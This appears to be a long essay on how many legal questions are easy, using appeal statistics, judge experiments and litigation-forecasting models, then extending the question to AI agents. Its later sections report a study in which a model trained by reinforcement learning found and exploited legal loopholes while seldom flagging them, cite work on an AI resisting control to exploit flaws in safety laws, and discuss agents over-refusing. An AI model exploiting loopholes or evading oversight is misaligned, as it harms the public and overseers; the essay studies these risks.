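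One lawyer's doubt or confidence can't show whether a question is hard, so a lawyer who finds a question difficult has good reason to ask others. If several of them find the answer obvious, the question was probably easy and the first lawyer was mistaken, but if they disagree about the answer, it was hard.

### The same courts under a heavier workload

The ideal test of how far law constrains judges would have the same judge decide the same case twice under different conditions, with no memory of the first time. Huang found a rough substitute in a surge of deportation appeals. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Attorney General ordered the immigration agency to speed up deportation cases, which led to tens of thousands of additional appeals. Most went to the Second Circuit, which covers New York, and the Ninth Circuit, raising each court's caseload by about 40%. The other circuits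 received few.

Huang studied how outcomes changed in other cases, namely civil appeals from trial courts on subjects such as banking, copyright and civil rights. Immigration appeals bypass the trial courts, so the surge in them had no obvious way to change the quality of the civil appeals. The judges also did not control the surge. Huang compared the change in outcomes in the two circuits that had the surge with the change in the other circuits over the same years, which removes the effect of any trend shared by all the circuits.

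Huang (2011) found in *Lightened Scrutiny* that the flooded courts began to overrule trial judges less often. The 2007 draft reports that three years into the surge, the share of appeals that ended in a reversal or an order to reconsider had fallen by 4 to 7 percentage points because of it, and the share that the courts dismissed before reaching the merits had risen by 6 to 7 points. The effect differed in size between appellants with and without lawyers, and between cases under federal and state law. The courts' choices about which opinions to publish hardly changed, although the rules give judges wide discretion over this.

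The results are open to dispute. The later article that the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog describes used the same data with different statistical methods. It found that reversal rates declined by only 1.3 percentage points in the Second Circuit, and it found no decline in the Ninth.

If Huang's estimates are right, the judges' workload, which had nothing to do with the law or the facts, changed the result in at least 4 of every 100 civil appeals in these courts. This is another lower bound on the share of open cases. The workload could also have changed some results in favor of appellants, which the net figure would not show, and many open cases may have come out the same way however busy the judges were.

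Huang's draft treats the change as a measure of discretion, on the view that a court that can decide similar cases differently must have had some leeway. But under Fischman's premise, a case that comes out one way in a quiet year and the other way in a busy one may be hard, or it may be an easy case that a court got wrong in one of those years. Several judges had described such errors. Edwards said that larger dockets lead to more mistakes. Richard Posner, another federal appeals judge, warned in 1996 that busy appeals courts might correct fewer of the trial courts' errors, and Ruggiero Aldisert warned that judges might affirm some decisions because a reversal requires a longer opinion.

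Judges also have leeway that has little to do with what the underlying rules mean. An appeals court has to decide how closely to examine a trial judge's work before it decides whether the work was wrong. Henry Friendly wrote in 1982 that the right level of scrutiny depends on weighing the benefits of a closer look against those of deferring to the trial judge. If the benefits of a closer look shrink when time is short, a busy court could reasonably defer more, even if the copyright statute is clear.

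### Many judges deciding one case

Experiments give many judges the same case, which avoids the problem of comparing different cases. In Klerman and Spamann (2024), *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, 61 US federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a fictitious car accident case. The case involved more than one state, so the judges first had to work out which state's law applied.

Klerman and Spamann varied three things at random. The court was in either Wyoming or South Dakota, so some judges had to choose the applicable law under a fixed rule and others under a flexible standard. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, which changed whether the applicable law limited damages. The materials also made either the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic. If law controls decisions, the awards should have followed the applicable law, and more closely under the rule than under the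 standard.

Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence of either effect, and no evidence that sympathy mattered. In an earlier version from 2021, they described the evidence on rules as somewhat stronger and reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a limit.

This is a difficulty for the easy-case reply, because a fixed rule about which state's law applies ought to produce easy cases. Either the limit clearly applied and many experienced judges made a clear error, or it didn't clearly apply and a question that the materials seemed to settle was in fact hard. However, the 61 judges were divided among eight versions of the case, about eight to each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of law. Choice of law is also notorious for constraining judges only loosely. Lutzi (2023) begins a blog summary of the experiment by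 noting how often critics have complained that the field gives American judges too much discretion.

An earlier and more troubling experiment, Spamann and Klöhn's *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case in an international tribunal. The briefs focused on one easily understood legal issue. Some judges received a weak precedent favoring one side, and others received a weak precedent favoring the other. Independently of the precedent, the defendant had one of two sets of legally irrelevant personal characteristics.

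Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's characteristics. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges affirmed the decision against the two defendants differed by 45 percent. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal arguments and policy, but didn't mention the defendant's characteristics. Capps treats the way judges write as evidence that the law leads them to their results, but this experiment shows that such evidence is weak, because judges can give legal reasons when something else made the difference.

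Spamann and Klöhn deliberately used a weak precedent, so their experiment doesn't show that law rarely constrains judges. When the law leaves a question open, we would expect judges to follow their sympathies. A direct test of easy cases would check whether an unsympathetic defendant still wins when the law is plainly on his side, which isn't possible with a weak precedent. An experiment with one case also can't show how common easy cases are, however many judges take part.

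### From appeals to questions that never reach court

If we trust the judges' estimates, we can use the odds formula to set an upper limit on the share of all legal questions that are hard. Suppose that 10% of appeals are hard. If hard questions are at least as likely as easy ones to reach an appeals court, then no more than 10% of all legal questions are hard. If they are ten times as likely, the figure is about 1%. If half the cases on a docket were hard, the same ratio would give about 9%.

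This is the best argument that appellate evidence can offer for the easy-case reply, and it improves on the philosophers' examples by producing a number. But the number depends on an upper limit on the share of hard cases among appeals, and only the judges' impressions supply one. Fischman's bound and Huang's comparison both produce lower limits. A low one is compatible with a high share of hard cases, and a high one, as in the asylum appeals, makes the upper limit on everything else too loose to be much use.

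Appeals also cover different subjects from the legal questions people face elsewhere. Labor, environmental and asylum cases are a small part of law, and a landlord's obligations or a shop's refund policy may be much clearer or much less clear. Schauer and Zeckhauser argue in *The Trouble with Cases* that the incentives of litigation tend to bring unusual situations to court. But unusual facts don't always make the law unclear, since a plain rule can clearly cover a bizarre accident.

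An appeal can also be easy when the underlying question is hard. On many issues, an appeals court decides only whether the trial judge's conclusion was reasonable, and three judges can readily agree that it was while disagreeing about the best answer. This problem is especially strong in the D.C. Circuit votes, because many labor and environmental appeals challenge a federal agency's decision. While courts still deferred to agencies under *Chevron*, a case about an unclear statute could be easy because the judges only had to decide whether the agency's reading was reasonable. An employer who had to decide what the same statute required before the agency had interpreted it had no such reading to rely on.

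## What forecasts of case outcomes show

Researchers have begun using forecasts to measure how many cases are easy, because forecasts can cover any lawsuit, including one that later settles, while judges' votes exist only for cases that judges decide. They give a forecaster the court record before the case has ended. The case counts as easy, in the sense of predictable, if the forecaster confidently predicts the outcome and predictions made with that confidence are nearly always right.

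### Calibration and entropy

A forecaster is calibrated if outcomes happen as often as the forecasts imply. One case can't show whether a model was right to give a plaintiff a 70% chance of winning. But if a calibrated model gives a thousand plaintiffs that chance, about 700 of them should win.

A calibrated forecast can still be useless. Someone who knew only how often each outcome occurs overall could give every case the same three probabilities and be perfectly calibrated. To pick out easy cases, the forecasts also have to concentrate on one outcome when a case is clear. Entropy measures how far a forecast falls short of that. With three outcomes it is

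H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃)

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities, ln is the natural logarithm, and an outcome with no chance of happening adds nothing.

| Plaintiff wins | Plaintiff loses | Settlement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.10 |

Entropy is an awkward measure of legal difficulty. Suppose one case has an even chance of settling, and the plaintiff is certain to win if it doesn't. It has the same entropy as a case that the plaintiff is equally likely to win or lose, although only the second case leaves any doubt about who would win in court. A case with a 70% chance of one outcome and a 15% chance of each of two others also counts as less predictable than a coin toss.

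### Civil suits in twelve states

Lera, Firouzi and colleagues measured predictability this way in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), using a random sample of 102,721 civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in state and federal courts in 12 US states. A language model extracted details such as the area of law, the types of parties and the damages claimed from 835,190 filings and orders. At each filing, a second model forecast whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. It used only the record up to that point, the results of similar cases that had already ended, and the past results of the judges and law firms. The researchers trained this second model on older cases and tested it on about 20,000 newer ones.

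The forecasts were correct for 61% of the test documents, compared with 45% for predicting a settlement every time. When the model gave a win or a loss more than 90% probability, it was right 97% of the time for wins and 95% for losses. But it gave probabilities that high for only about one document in twenty.

Lera and colleagues treat this near-certain share as a lower bound on the share of filed cases that are legally easy, and say it suggests that outcomes clear from the record are the exception. The share of cases is probably higher than one in twenty, because long cases contribute more documents and are harder to predict. The figure also leaves out confident forecasts of settlement. But an outcome can be nearly certain for reasons unrelated to the law, such as a defendant's failure to respond, so the figure isn't a true lower bound on legally easy cases.

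Predictability varied a good deal by area of law. Tort cases were the most predictable, with entropy 0.69 standard deviations below that of bankruptcy cases, the baseline. Property, intellectual property and business cases were less predictable than the baseline, with entropy 0.37, 0.33 and 0.27 standard deviations above it. Contract and employment cases did not differ significantly from bankruptcy cases. State cases were more predictable than federal ones, by 0.21 standard deviations, probably because state courts handle so many routine claims. Cases with a company on either side were harder to predict than those with individuals or government bodies.

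The tort result is a reason not to read these figures as a ranking of how clear the law is. Much of tort law depends on whether someone took reasonable care, which is one of the vaguest standards lawyers use. Waldfogel's estimates suggested the opposite of the tort result, but Lera and colleagues note that he estimated the parties' uncertainty in cases that reach trial, whereas their own forecasts cover all filed cases, including those that end early. Tort suits could be predictable as a group because most end in the same few ways, while the few that reach trial remain very uncertain.

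### More documents, but no more certainty

The average entropy, or uncertainty, of the forecasts rose from about 0.77 for the earliest documents to about 0.88 for the latest, even though by then the parties had answered each other and the judge had ruled on motions. The average rose because predictable cases ended early. Among cases that eventually ran to the same length, entropy stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84 throughout, so cases that would last a long time were already hard to predict at the first filing.

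More detailed information didn't help with the hardest cases either. The researchers compared their full model with a simpler one that lacked the text of filings, comparable cases, and the records of judges and law firms. In the most predictable fifteenth of the documents, the two models rarely disagreed, and when they did, the full model was right 90% of the time. In the least predictable fifteenth, they disagreed on 45% of documents, and the simpler model was right slightly more often than the full one.

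This is what we would expect if the law leaves some disputes open, because then no number of filings would reveal an answer. But the model may also have lacked information that mattered. Lera and colleagues left out exhibits, which they said rarely bear on the merits, even though a contract or medical record would usually appear there. The model also had no information about how witnesses would perform under questioning. The researchers say they can't separate legal indeterminacy from missing information with their data.

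### Whether predictable cases settle

Lera and colleagues found that more than half of documents with low to intermediate entropy came from cases that settled, compared with about a quarter of the most predictable documents and about a third of the least predictable. In the Priest–Klein model, by contrast, the parties settle clear cases most readily because they have little to disagree about.

The forecasts suggest that many clear cases end without any bargaining. A defendant who is bound to lose may not bother to respond, and a judge may dismiss a plainly weak claim. Models of settlement assume that both parties are prepared to fight, but in much routine litigation only one side turns up. When the predicted chance of winning is in the middle of the range, both sides face a real risk of losing, which gives them a reason to compromise.

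The first reason to be cautious about this pattern is that the entropy measure produces part of it automatically. A forecast with maximum entropy gives settlement a one-third chance, so if the model is calibrated, about a third of those cases will settle whatever the parties' reasons. Most near-certain forecasts are of a win or a loss, so few of the most predictable cases settle. Lera and colleagues acknowledge this and propose repeating the analysis with a measure that excludes settlement.

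Second, many settlements are missing from the data. When parties settle privately, the court record often shows only that the plaintiff dropped the suit, and the study counts that as a loss. Its settlement rate is therefore 34%, about half the rate that Eisenberg and Lanvers estimated for two federal districts. If an insurer quickly pays an undeniable claim in full and the plaintiff withdraws, the case would appear as a defeat for the plaintiff, even though it is the kind of easy case that is supposed to settle.

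If the pattern survives better data, the easy-case reply will need rewording more than abandoning. Its proponents usually claim that easy cases settle or never arise. But the reply only requires that easy cases end before they reach the published appeals that scholars read, and an uncontested judgment ends a case as effectively as a settlement does. The finding that predictable cases end early supports this version, but it also means we can't assume that the suits judges decide are harder than those that settle. The study doesn't cover disputes that never went to court.

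### The Supreme Court's 2024 term

In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a language model on US Supreme Court cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms, giving it the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument (the hearing at which the justices question the lawyers). The model then forecast each justice's vote in the 56 cases of the 2024 term, and Stiglitz combined the forecasts for each case into a probability that the Court would reverse the lower court.

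The model correctly predicted the outcomes of 46 cases (82%) and 74% of the votes. Its probabilities for individual votes were off by about six percentage points on average, which is fairly good calibration. But the Court reverses most of the decisions it reviews, so predicting reversal every time would have been right in 41 cases (73%).

Stiglitz compares the results across areas of law. The model was right in all 8 civil rights cases and 11 of the 12 on judicial power, but only 12 of the 16 on economic activity and 6 of the 10 on criminal procedure. He suggests that the less predictable areas may be ones where the law does not determine an answer, as Hart described. With so few cases, two or three different results would change the ranking considerably.

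He considers two other explanations. The model may be worse at some subjects, though he thinks this unlikely for a model trained on so much text. Or people facing prison may pursue long shots that a business would drop, which would bring more doubtful questions to court even if criminal procedure were no less clear than other law. He replies to the second that law ought to be more predictable where the stakes are higher. That may be so, but a standard for how predictable law should be doesn't help to show that the law is unclear.

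The selection test is more original. Forecasts can distinguish a court that hears only close cases from one that hears equal numbers of certain wins and certain losses, while a win rate near 50% can't. In the 2024 term, the predicted chance of reversal averaged about 65%, and few cases were near 0% or 100%. Stiglitz concludes that the results largely support Priest and Klein, once we allow for the justices' habit of choosing cases they want to reverse.

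However, a forecaster who lacks information will also produce middling probabilities. Someone who gave every case in that term a 73% chance of reversal would have been perfectly calibrated and would have found no sure losers. The justices also choose which cases to hear, so they may have removed the sure losers regardless of what the litigants did. Stiglitz proposes a better test, which would compare forecasts for these cases with forecasts for appeals that ended in the courts one level below.

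Much of the model's accuracy also came from the oral argument. Without the transcripts, a version of the model correctly predicted 71% of cases, slightly worse than always choosing reversal. People have to decide whether an act is lawful long before any justice asks about it, so even the 82% figure is weak evidence of how well the law guides them in advance. Forecasts based on the justices' questions can also be wrong. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman 2026) describes *Chatrie*, a case about police use of cellphone location records. After the argument, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to allow the practice and had not embraced Chatrie's constitutional challenge. The Court later ruled six to three that obtaining his records was a search under the Fourth Amendment.

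### Where the predictability comes from

The Supreme Court forecasts were about as accurate when the justices split as when they all agreed. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 87% of the unanimous cases and 89% of those decided six to three, many of which divided the justices along familiar ideological lines. It did best on cases decided in June, at the end of the Court's term, which tend to be the most controversial. It got 90% of those right, compared with 67% of the cases from March to May. A case that splits the Court by ideology is unlikely to be an easy case, even if its outcome is predictable.

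Stillwell and Harrington (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Predicting the Court* after testing four general-purpose language models on every argued case of the 2025 term. Much of the models' accuracy on individual justices came from relying on the Court's usual ideological alignment rather than analyzing the particular case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

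*Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* (Dunn, Sagun and colleagues, 2017) reports about 80% accuracy in predicting, on the day a case opened, whether a US immigration judge would grant asylum. Knowing only which judge had the case gave 71% accuracy, a modest gain over the 65% from always predicting a refusal, but some judges granted or refused nearly every application they heard. The most predictable judges also held fewer hearings before deciding. Some of this regularity is the kind Singer described, which comes from the judges and not from the law.

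Unequal parties can make outcomes predictable as well, as in the bulk suits that lenders win against borrowers without lawyers.

A case can also look unpredictable when the law is clear, because the facts are in dispute or the forecaster isn't very good. Players of FantasySCOTUS, an online league for predicting Supreme Court decisions, collectively predicted 81% of the votes correctly in the 2024 term, seven points more than Stiglitz's model. The league's best players have correctly predicted up to 85% of cases, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026). Stiglitz's model was built on Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024 that is now well behind the best ones. A newer model might make many of the same cases look easier without any change in the law. Accuracy also depends on the training data. When Lera and colleagues trained their model on data from some states and tested it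 on others, its accuracy fell from 61% to 54%.

One result from Lera and colleagues is more encouraging for defenders of easy cases. In ordinary civil suits, knowing the judge and the law firms added little to the forecast once the model had the record and the results of similar cases. If judges' personal leanings were the main reason outcomes are predictable, their identities should have mattered more, as they did in asylum cases. The evidence is limited, because a judge's leanings may already have influenced the earlier rulings the forecast relied on, and if judges share an outlook, knowing which one has the case would add little even if that outlook shaped the result. A more direct test would give forecasters a legal question with agreed facts and withhold the judge's name. As a step toward such a test, Lera and colleagues propose linking each forecast to the legal questions at issue.

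## Whether the argument carries over to new conduct by AI agents

The evidence so far concerns legal questions raised by what people do. The easy-case argument extends to AI agents only if the legal questions their conduct raises are more like those of everyday life than like the disputes that reach court.

Existing legal rules often plainly cover what AI agents do. An agent that books a train, answers a complaint or pays an invoice is doing what office workers have done for decades, under rules that lawyers rarely argue about. A new kind of actor doesn't necessarily create a new legal question. The telephone raised a few questions about when and where people make a contract, but the law on price, delivery and defective goods stayed the same.

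*Superintelligence and Law* describes a start-up whose founder gives the work to three AI agents. One collects data from websites, one searches patents for product ideas, and one writes forecasts for investors. The legal questions are whether the agents followed the websites' terms, respected other inventors' rights and avoided misleading the investors, which are the same questions a lawyer would ask about human employees.

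### Buying a spare part

Suppose the pump in a woman's dishwasher fails, and she tells an AI agent to buy a replacement for under $60. The agent compares shops, orders from one and pays with her card. These are the main legal questions under US law.

| Legal question | Standing |
|---|---|
| May she buy the pump, and may the shop sell it? | Settled: yes |
| May the agent read the shop's public pages? | Settled in practice if the shop allows it, open if the shop has told agents to stay out |
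| May the agent pose as a plumber to get a trade discount? | Settled: no |
| May the agent pay with her card? | Settled: yes, within the limits she set |
| Can a contract arise if no person looks at the order? | Settled: yes |
| Does the order bind her? | Settled if the agent kept to her instructions, open if it strayed |
| Which of the shop's terms apply? | Settled for the price, open for the small print |
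| Has the shop told her about returns if only the agent read the page? | Open |
| Who bears the loss if the agent orders the wrong pump? | Open |

The rule on contracts without human review is older than today's agents. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model statutes for the states, included it in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) in 1999. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Every state except New York has adopted the act, and Massachusetts's version is almost word for word the same. The Commissioners' official comments explain that the intention a contract needs comes from how people program and use the machine. The Commissioners also foresaw that artificial intelligence might let such programs act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition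 of "electronic agent" if it did. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that today's purchasing agents can probably bind their users.

The law on small print is less certain. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* discusses whether an arbitration clause or warranty limit becomes part of the contract, and whether the buyer accepts the terms when she sets up the agent or when the agent clicks. According to Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur*, it is also unclear whether a retailer can meet its duty to tell consumers about cancellation and returns by telling their agents.

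Lawyers may even disagree about the wrong pump. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) reads section 10(2) of UETA as letting customers reverse a purchase if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct an error. But the section covers errors individuals make when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. In this example, the woman made no error, and the agent was hers. The official comment leaves an agent's own errors mostly to the general law of mistake, where it can matter whether the seller had reason to know of the mistake.

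Most of these open questions concern who bears a loss or what the shop must do, so the agent can obey the law without answering them. Only the question about access concerns whether the agent may act at all. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* warns that if a merchant has expressly revoked an agent's access, the agent's creator and possibly its user could be liable under hacking statutes. The agent can avoid that risk by buying from another shop.

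So the purchase supports the easy-case argument, but the table can't be used to calculate a percentage, because a longer list of questions would give a different one.

### When the line itself is uncertain

In the Priest–Klein model, both sides know the decision standard y\* and can misjudge only the facts. For new conduct, they may also misjudge where the standard lies. Suppose each side's estimate of y\* has its own error, independent of the other side's and of both factual errors. What matters to each side is the distance between the conduct and the standard, so the two kinds of error combine:

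σ = √(σF² + σL²)

Here σF is the typical factual error and σL is the typical legal error. If σF is 1 and σL is 2, then σ is √5, or about 2.2. The band of disputes with a real chance of going to trial is therefore about 2.2 times as wide as with factual error alone.

With the same trial and settlement costs as before, the chance that a dispute two units from the standard goes to trial rises from 4% to 16%. At three units, it rises from 0.5% to about 11%. If disputes are spread evenly along the line, there will be 2.2 times as many trials.

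The same arithmetic applies to an agent deciding whether to act. To be 95% sure of staying on the lawful side of the line, it has to keep 1.6 units away when only the facts are uncertain and 3.7 units away when the law is uncertain too. A perfect log of its own conduct would eliminate factual error, but would reduce σ only from 2.2 to 2.

These error sizes are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Legal errors this large are also implausible for most of what agents do. A speed limit is the same whether a person or a computer is driving, and the ban on posing as a plumber to get a discount doesn't become vague when software writes the message. The wider band matters where courts haven't yet decided how an old rule applies, as with the shop that tells agents to stay out. It should narrow once they decide.

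### Duties written for people

US law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents aren't persons. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, accepts that telling an AI system to follow the law is therefore currently rather like telling a cow to follow it. He describes two ways to make the instruction meaningful.

Under the *fictive approach*, an AI agent breaks the law if it does something that would be illegal for a human. *Superintelligence and Law* points out that California and New York already use this device in statutes on advanced AI, which refer to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. Under the *actual approach*, the law would impose duties on the agents themselves, without necessarily giving them any rights.

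O'Keefe prefers the actual approach in some cases, mainly because the comparison with a human may not hold. Agents may soon copy themselves, predict almost perfectly what their copies are thinking, and deal with hundreds of people at once. Under antitrust law, for example, competing shops break the law if they agree on a price, but usually not if each arrives at the same price independently. Suppose copies of one agent set prices for rival shops, and each can work out what the others will charge. No human shopkeepers have ever been in that position, so a court can't determine whether the copies have agreed on anything by imagining humans in their place. The fictive approach also fails for any new law that applies only to AI systems, since a human couldn't break it.

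Many laws also depend on what someone knew or intended. The United Nations model law on automated contracting describes a "disconnect" between the parties and their contractual actions, which grows as the systems become more complex. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could infer an agent's mental state from its instructions, the information it received and its written reasoning, just as they infer a person's from outside evidence. They also suggest that designers could sometimes ignore the mental element. For example, it can be a crime to obtain property by knowingly or recklessly making a false statement. An agent that never made false statements to obtain property would comply with that law, whatever its state of mind. Ignoring the mental element makes the rule clearer but stricter, because an honest mistake would count as a breach.

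Other laws require people to act reasonably. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports doubts about whether a reasonable human is the right standard for systems that may outperform people. Under one proposal, an AI system would be unreasonable if it causes injuries more often than all actors, human and AI, who do the same thing. That might work for a court with accident statistics, but an agent can't use it to decide whether a single act is reasonable.

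How much doubt this adds depends on the act. The fictive approach works well for the pump, because a person could have bought it in the same way. Mental states are also harder to establish after an act than before it. A court has to reconstruct what the agent "knew" from its records, while an agent about to describe a pump as new only has to check whether its information shows that the pump is used. The serious difficulties arise when agents act in ways or on a scale that no person could, and the easy cases of human law are little guide to how often that will happen.

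### Agents that look for loopholes

Unclear legal questions are more likely to be litigated because the parties disagree about the answers. An AI agent that pursues a goal may also face unclear questions more often, if the most rewarding acts lie close to the edge of what the law allows.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested this in simulations of 32 real sets of rules, on subjects such as airline tickets and drug patents. People had found loopholes in all of them, and authorities had later closed most of the loopholes with amendments. The researchers removed the amendments and trained a language model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns higher scores. They showed the model the rules and the scoring criteria but didn't tell it to look for loopholes. Whenever one of its plans exploited a loophole, their system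 added a rule against that plan and training continued.

The model's plans exploited the weaknesses behind 61% of the missing amendments. In the airline simulation, where it earned points for reaching a destination cheaply, its plans included buying a ticket to somewhere further on and skipping the last flight, travelling with hand luggage only, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts separate from such bookings. Scoring penalties up to 20 times as large delayed the first loophole but hardly reduced the number of known loopholes the model eventually found. When asked to review its own plans, the model flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

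These results show that a model can move towards loopholes without any instruction to do so, but not how often agents in ordinary use will. Liu and colleagues chose rules with known loopholes and simulated the consequences. The model also had much of its ability to find loopholes before the training. Sampling plans from the original model, with the same total number of attempts, uncovered 54% of the weaknesses.

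*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) bears more directly on unclear law. When a user's ambiguous request conflicted with a model's other instructions, models tended to choose the reading that suited those instructions. The study also tests models on tax provisions in which "and" and "or" leave it unclear which conditions belong together, with instructions to minimize the tax bill.

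Loopholes do not always create hard cases, though. If a rule plainly permits an act that its drafters would have banned had they thought of it, the act is lawful and the case is easy. The case becomes hard when a court might follow the rule's purpose over its wording, which is the choice between letter and spirit that Hernandez Delgado raised. An agent that looks for loopholes will therefore find both easy and hard cases. If 1% of the acts open to it raise hard questions, and it is ten times as likely to choose any one of those as any other act, about 9% of its acts will raise hard questions.

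People look for loopholes as well. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites Bruce Schneier's comparison of tax lawyers and accountants to hackers who search the tax code for weaknesses. Tax law has kept working despite them, partly because courts can disregard some transactions that have no real purpose except avoiding tax. But a good tax adviser is expensive, while an agent could search for loopholes in every routine task. *Legal Zero-Days* (2025) considers the more extreme possibility that an advanced system that resists human control could find flaws that invalidate AI safety laws and wait for the right moment to use those flaws.

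### Doubtful tasks from users

Users may also give agents a disproportionate share of legally doubtful tasks. Someone who wants a competitor's customer list may hesitate to ask an employee, who could object, resign or testify. The workshop proceedings note that the people who direct agents may include bad actors and people who don't care about others' interests.

Bad actors can also bring easy cases. A request to steal a password is one, and an AI agent should refuse it. The evidence on self-represented litigants suggests something similar. Complaints with signs of AI writing failed more often than others, which we would not expect if AI help mostly encouraged closely balanced claims.

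The harder requests come from people with a plausible argument, such as a landlord who wants to keep a deposit for damage that might be ordinary wear. Nobody has published counts of such requests to agents, or compared them with what people ask human assistants to do. Users also have good reason to hand over dull, routine work, and those requests could easily outnumber the doubtful ones.

### Law that needs lawsuits

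The easy-case argument relies partly on courts having already answered many questions. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) reports Professor Hoffman's view that courts have historically adapted old doctrines to new technology case by case, and treats as an open question whether that will be enough for transactions by agents.

Courts can clarify the law only if someone sues, and few people will sue over a $60 pump. If the shop's terms require arbitration, the dispute goes to a private arbitrator, whose ruling usually creates no precedent and may be confidential. Arbitrators could therefore settle thousands of such disputes without making the law clearer for later buyers. AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* presents a paper by Hoffman and Bridget McCormack, the arbitration organization's president, on who is responsible for an agent's errors and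 which terms and jurisdiction apply.

Law-following agents might further delay court rulings on new conduct. If every agent refuses to enter a shop's website when its right to do so is unclear, no shop will have anything to sue over, and no court will decide whether agents may enter. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

Legislatures and regulators can also answer legal questions before anyone sues. State legislatures adopted section 14 of UETA without waiting for a dispute over a contract between two machines, and regulators can issue guidance. In court, a company with thousands of similar transactions has more reason to seek a ruling than one customer does. New law will probably become clear first where large companies have money at stake or a legislature takes an interest, while the law on small harms to scattered individuals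 may stay uncertain for years.

### A small share of a very large number

If a million agents each took 100 legally significant actions a day, and one action in 10,000 raised an open question, there would be 10,000 open questions a day. A week of these questions would outnumber a year's appeals in the US federal courts.

But the count matters less than the harm. In an invented breakdown of those 10,000 questions, each act has an even chance of turning out to be unlawful.

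| Kind of act | Open questions a day | Harm if unlawful | Expected harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small purchases | 9,900 | $20 | $99,000 |
| Business disputes | 99 | $2,000 | $99,000 |
| A decision affecting a hospital or power company | 1 | $5,000,000 | $2,500,000 |

The decision in the last row accounts for about 93% of the expected harm. Cutting the number of open questions by 99% would achieve little if this one remained, while leaving every small purchase in doubt would do fairly little harm. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly say that avoiding murder matters far more than avoiding jaywalking, and that requiring agents to obey every law may be too burdensome.

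The number of purchases that raise an open legal question also overstates how much law is missing. All 9,900 might raise the same question, such as whether telling an agent about the returns policy counts as telling the customer, and one statute could then answer it for all of them. Until then, if the agents run on the same model, they may all adopt the same wrong answer. Human buyers would make different mistakes, and an observant shop or customer would catch some of them.

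### What an agent can do about an open question

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent relying on its own reading of the law might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and that agents acting on such conclusions could threaten the stability of the legal order. They find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would decide. When federal judges must apply state law that the state's courts haven't made clear, they similarly estimate how the state's highest court would rule.

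They concede that prediction has limits. Many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court, so there may be no ruling to predict. That is a large gap, because they most want law-following agents in government. When predicting, the agent must also disregard its ability to hide the evidence, bribe a judge or persuade the president to grant a pardon, since none of these makes an act lawful.

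It is harder to decide whether an agent should take account of lawful influences on judges that aren't part of the law, such as ideology. Much of the accuracy of Supreme Court vote forecasts comes from the justices' ideological alignment. An agent that used such forecasts would treat an act as lawful because of who sits on the court, and might change its behaviour after an appointment even though no rule had changed. If the agent ignored ideology, it would predict less accurately, and where the law doesn't determine an answer it might have no basis for a prediction.

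If many agents followed the same prediction, individual judges would also have a lot of power. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine one trial judge changing how every law-following agent interprets a law. They suggest sending disputes about the law that applies to such agents to panels of trial judges chosen at random from around the country.

Another approach is to refuse any act whose risk of being illegal is above some threshold. A single threshold works badly because it ignores the size of the harm. At 10%, the agent would refuse a $20 purchase with a 15% risk of being unlawful but go ahead with an act that had a 5% risk of causing $5 million in unlawful harm. The expected harm is $3 in the first case and $250,000 in the second. Deciding by expected harm instead would fix this, but the agent would then commit plainly illegal acts whenever they did little damage. A workable rule would have to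 forbid clear violations of the laws that the agent must follow, and weigh harm only when the law is in doubt.

O'Keefe and colleagues don't say where the threshold should be, but they doubt that agents should avoid every act they predict may be unlawful. The workshop proceedings add that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws, and that automatic compliance could give force to rules that lawmakers never expected anyone to apply so strictly. Agents that refuse too much also become less useful without making anyone safer.

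The agent could also ask a lawyer. If each of the 10,000 daily questions took half an hour, answering them all would take 625 lawyers working eight-hour days. Answering only the 100 most serious would take about six. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to consult human lawyers in some situations but think doing so for every legal question would make the agents far less efficient. They suggest that specialized AI lawyers could give most of the advice.

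An agent that asks several AI lawyers the same question to see whether they disagree needs their answers to be independent, and five copies of the same model don't give independent answers.

Avoiding the legal question is often easier than answering it. If the shop's terms include an arbitration clause, the agent can show it to the woman before ordering, which takes her a minute and removes the doubt about whether she saw it. If a shop bans agents, the agent can probably find the same pump at another shop. An agent that decides whether a family keeps its housing benefit has less freedom, because it can't choose a different statute, and refusing to decide may leave the family without the money.

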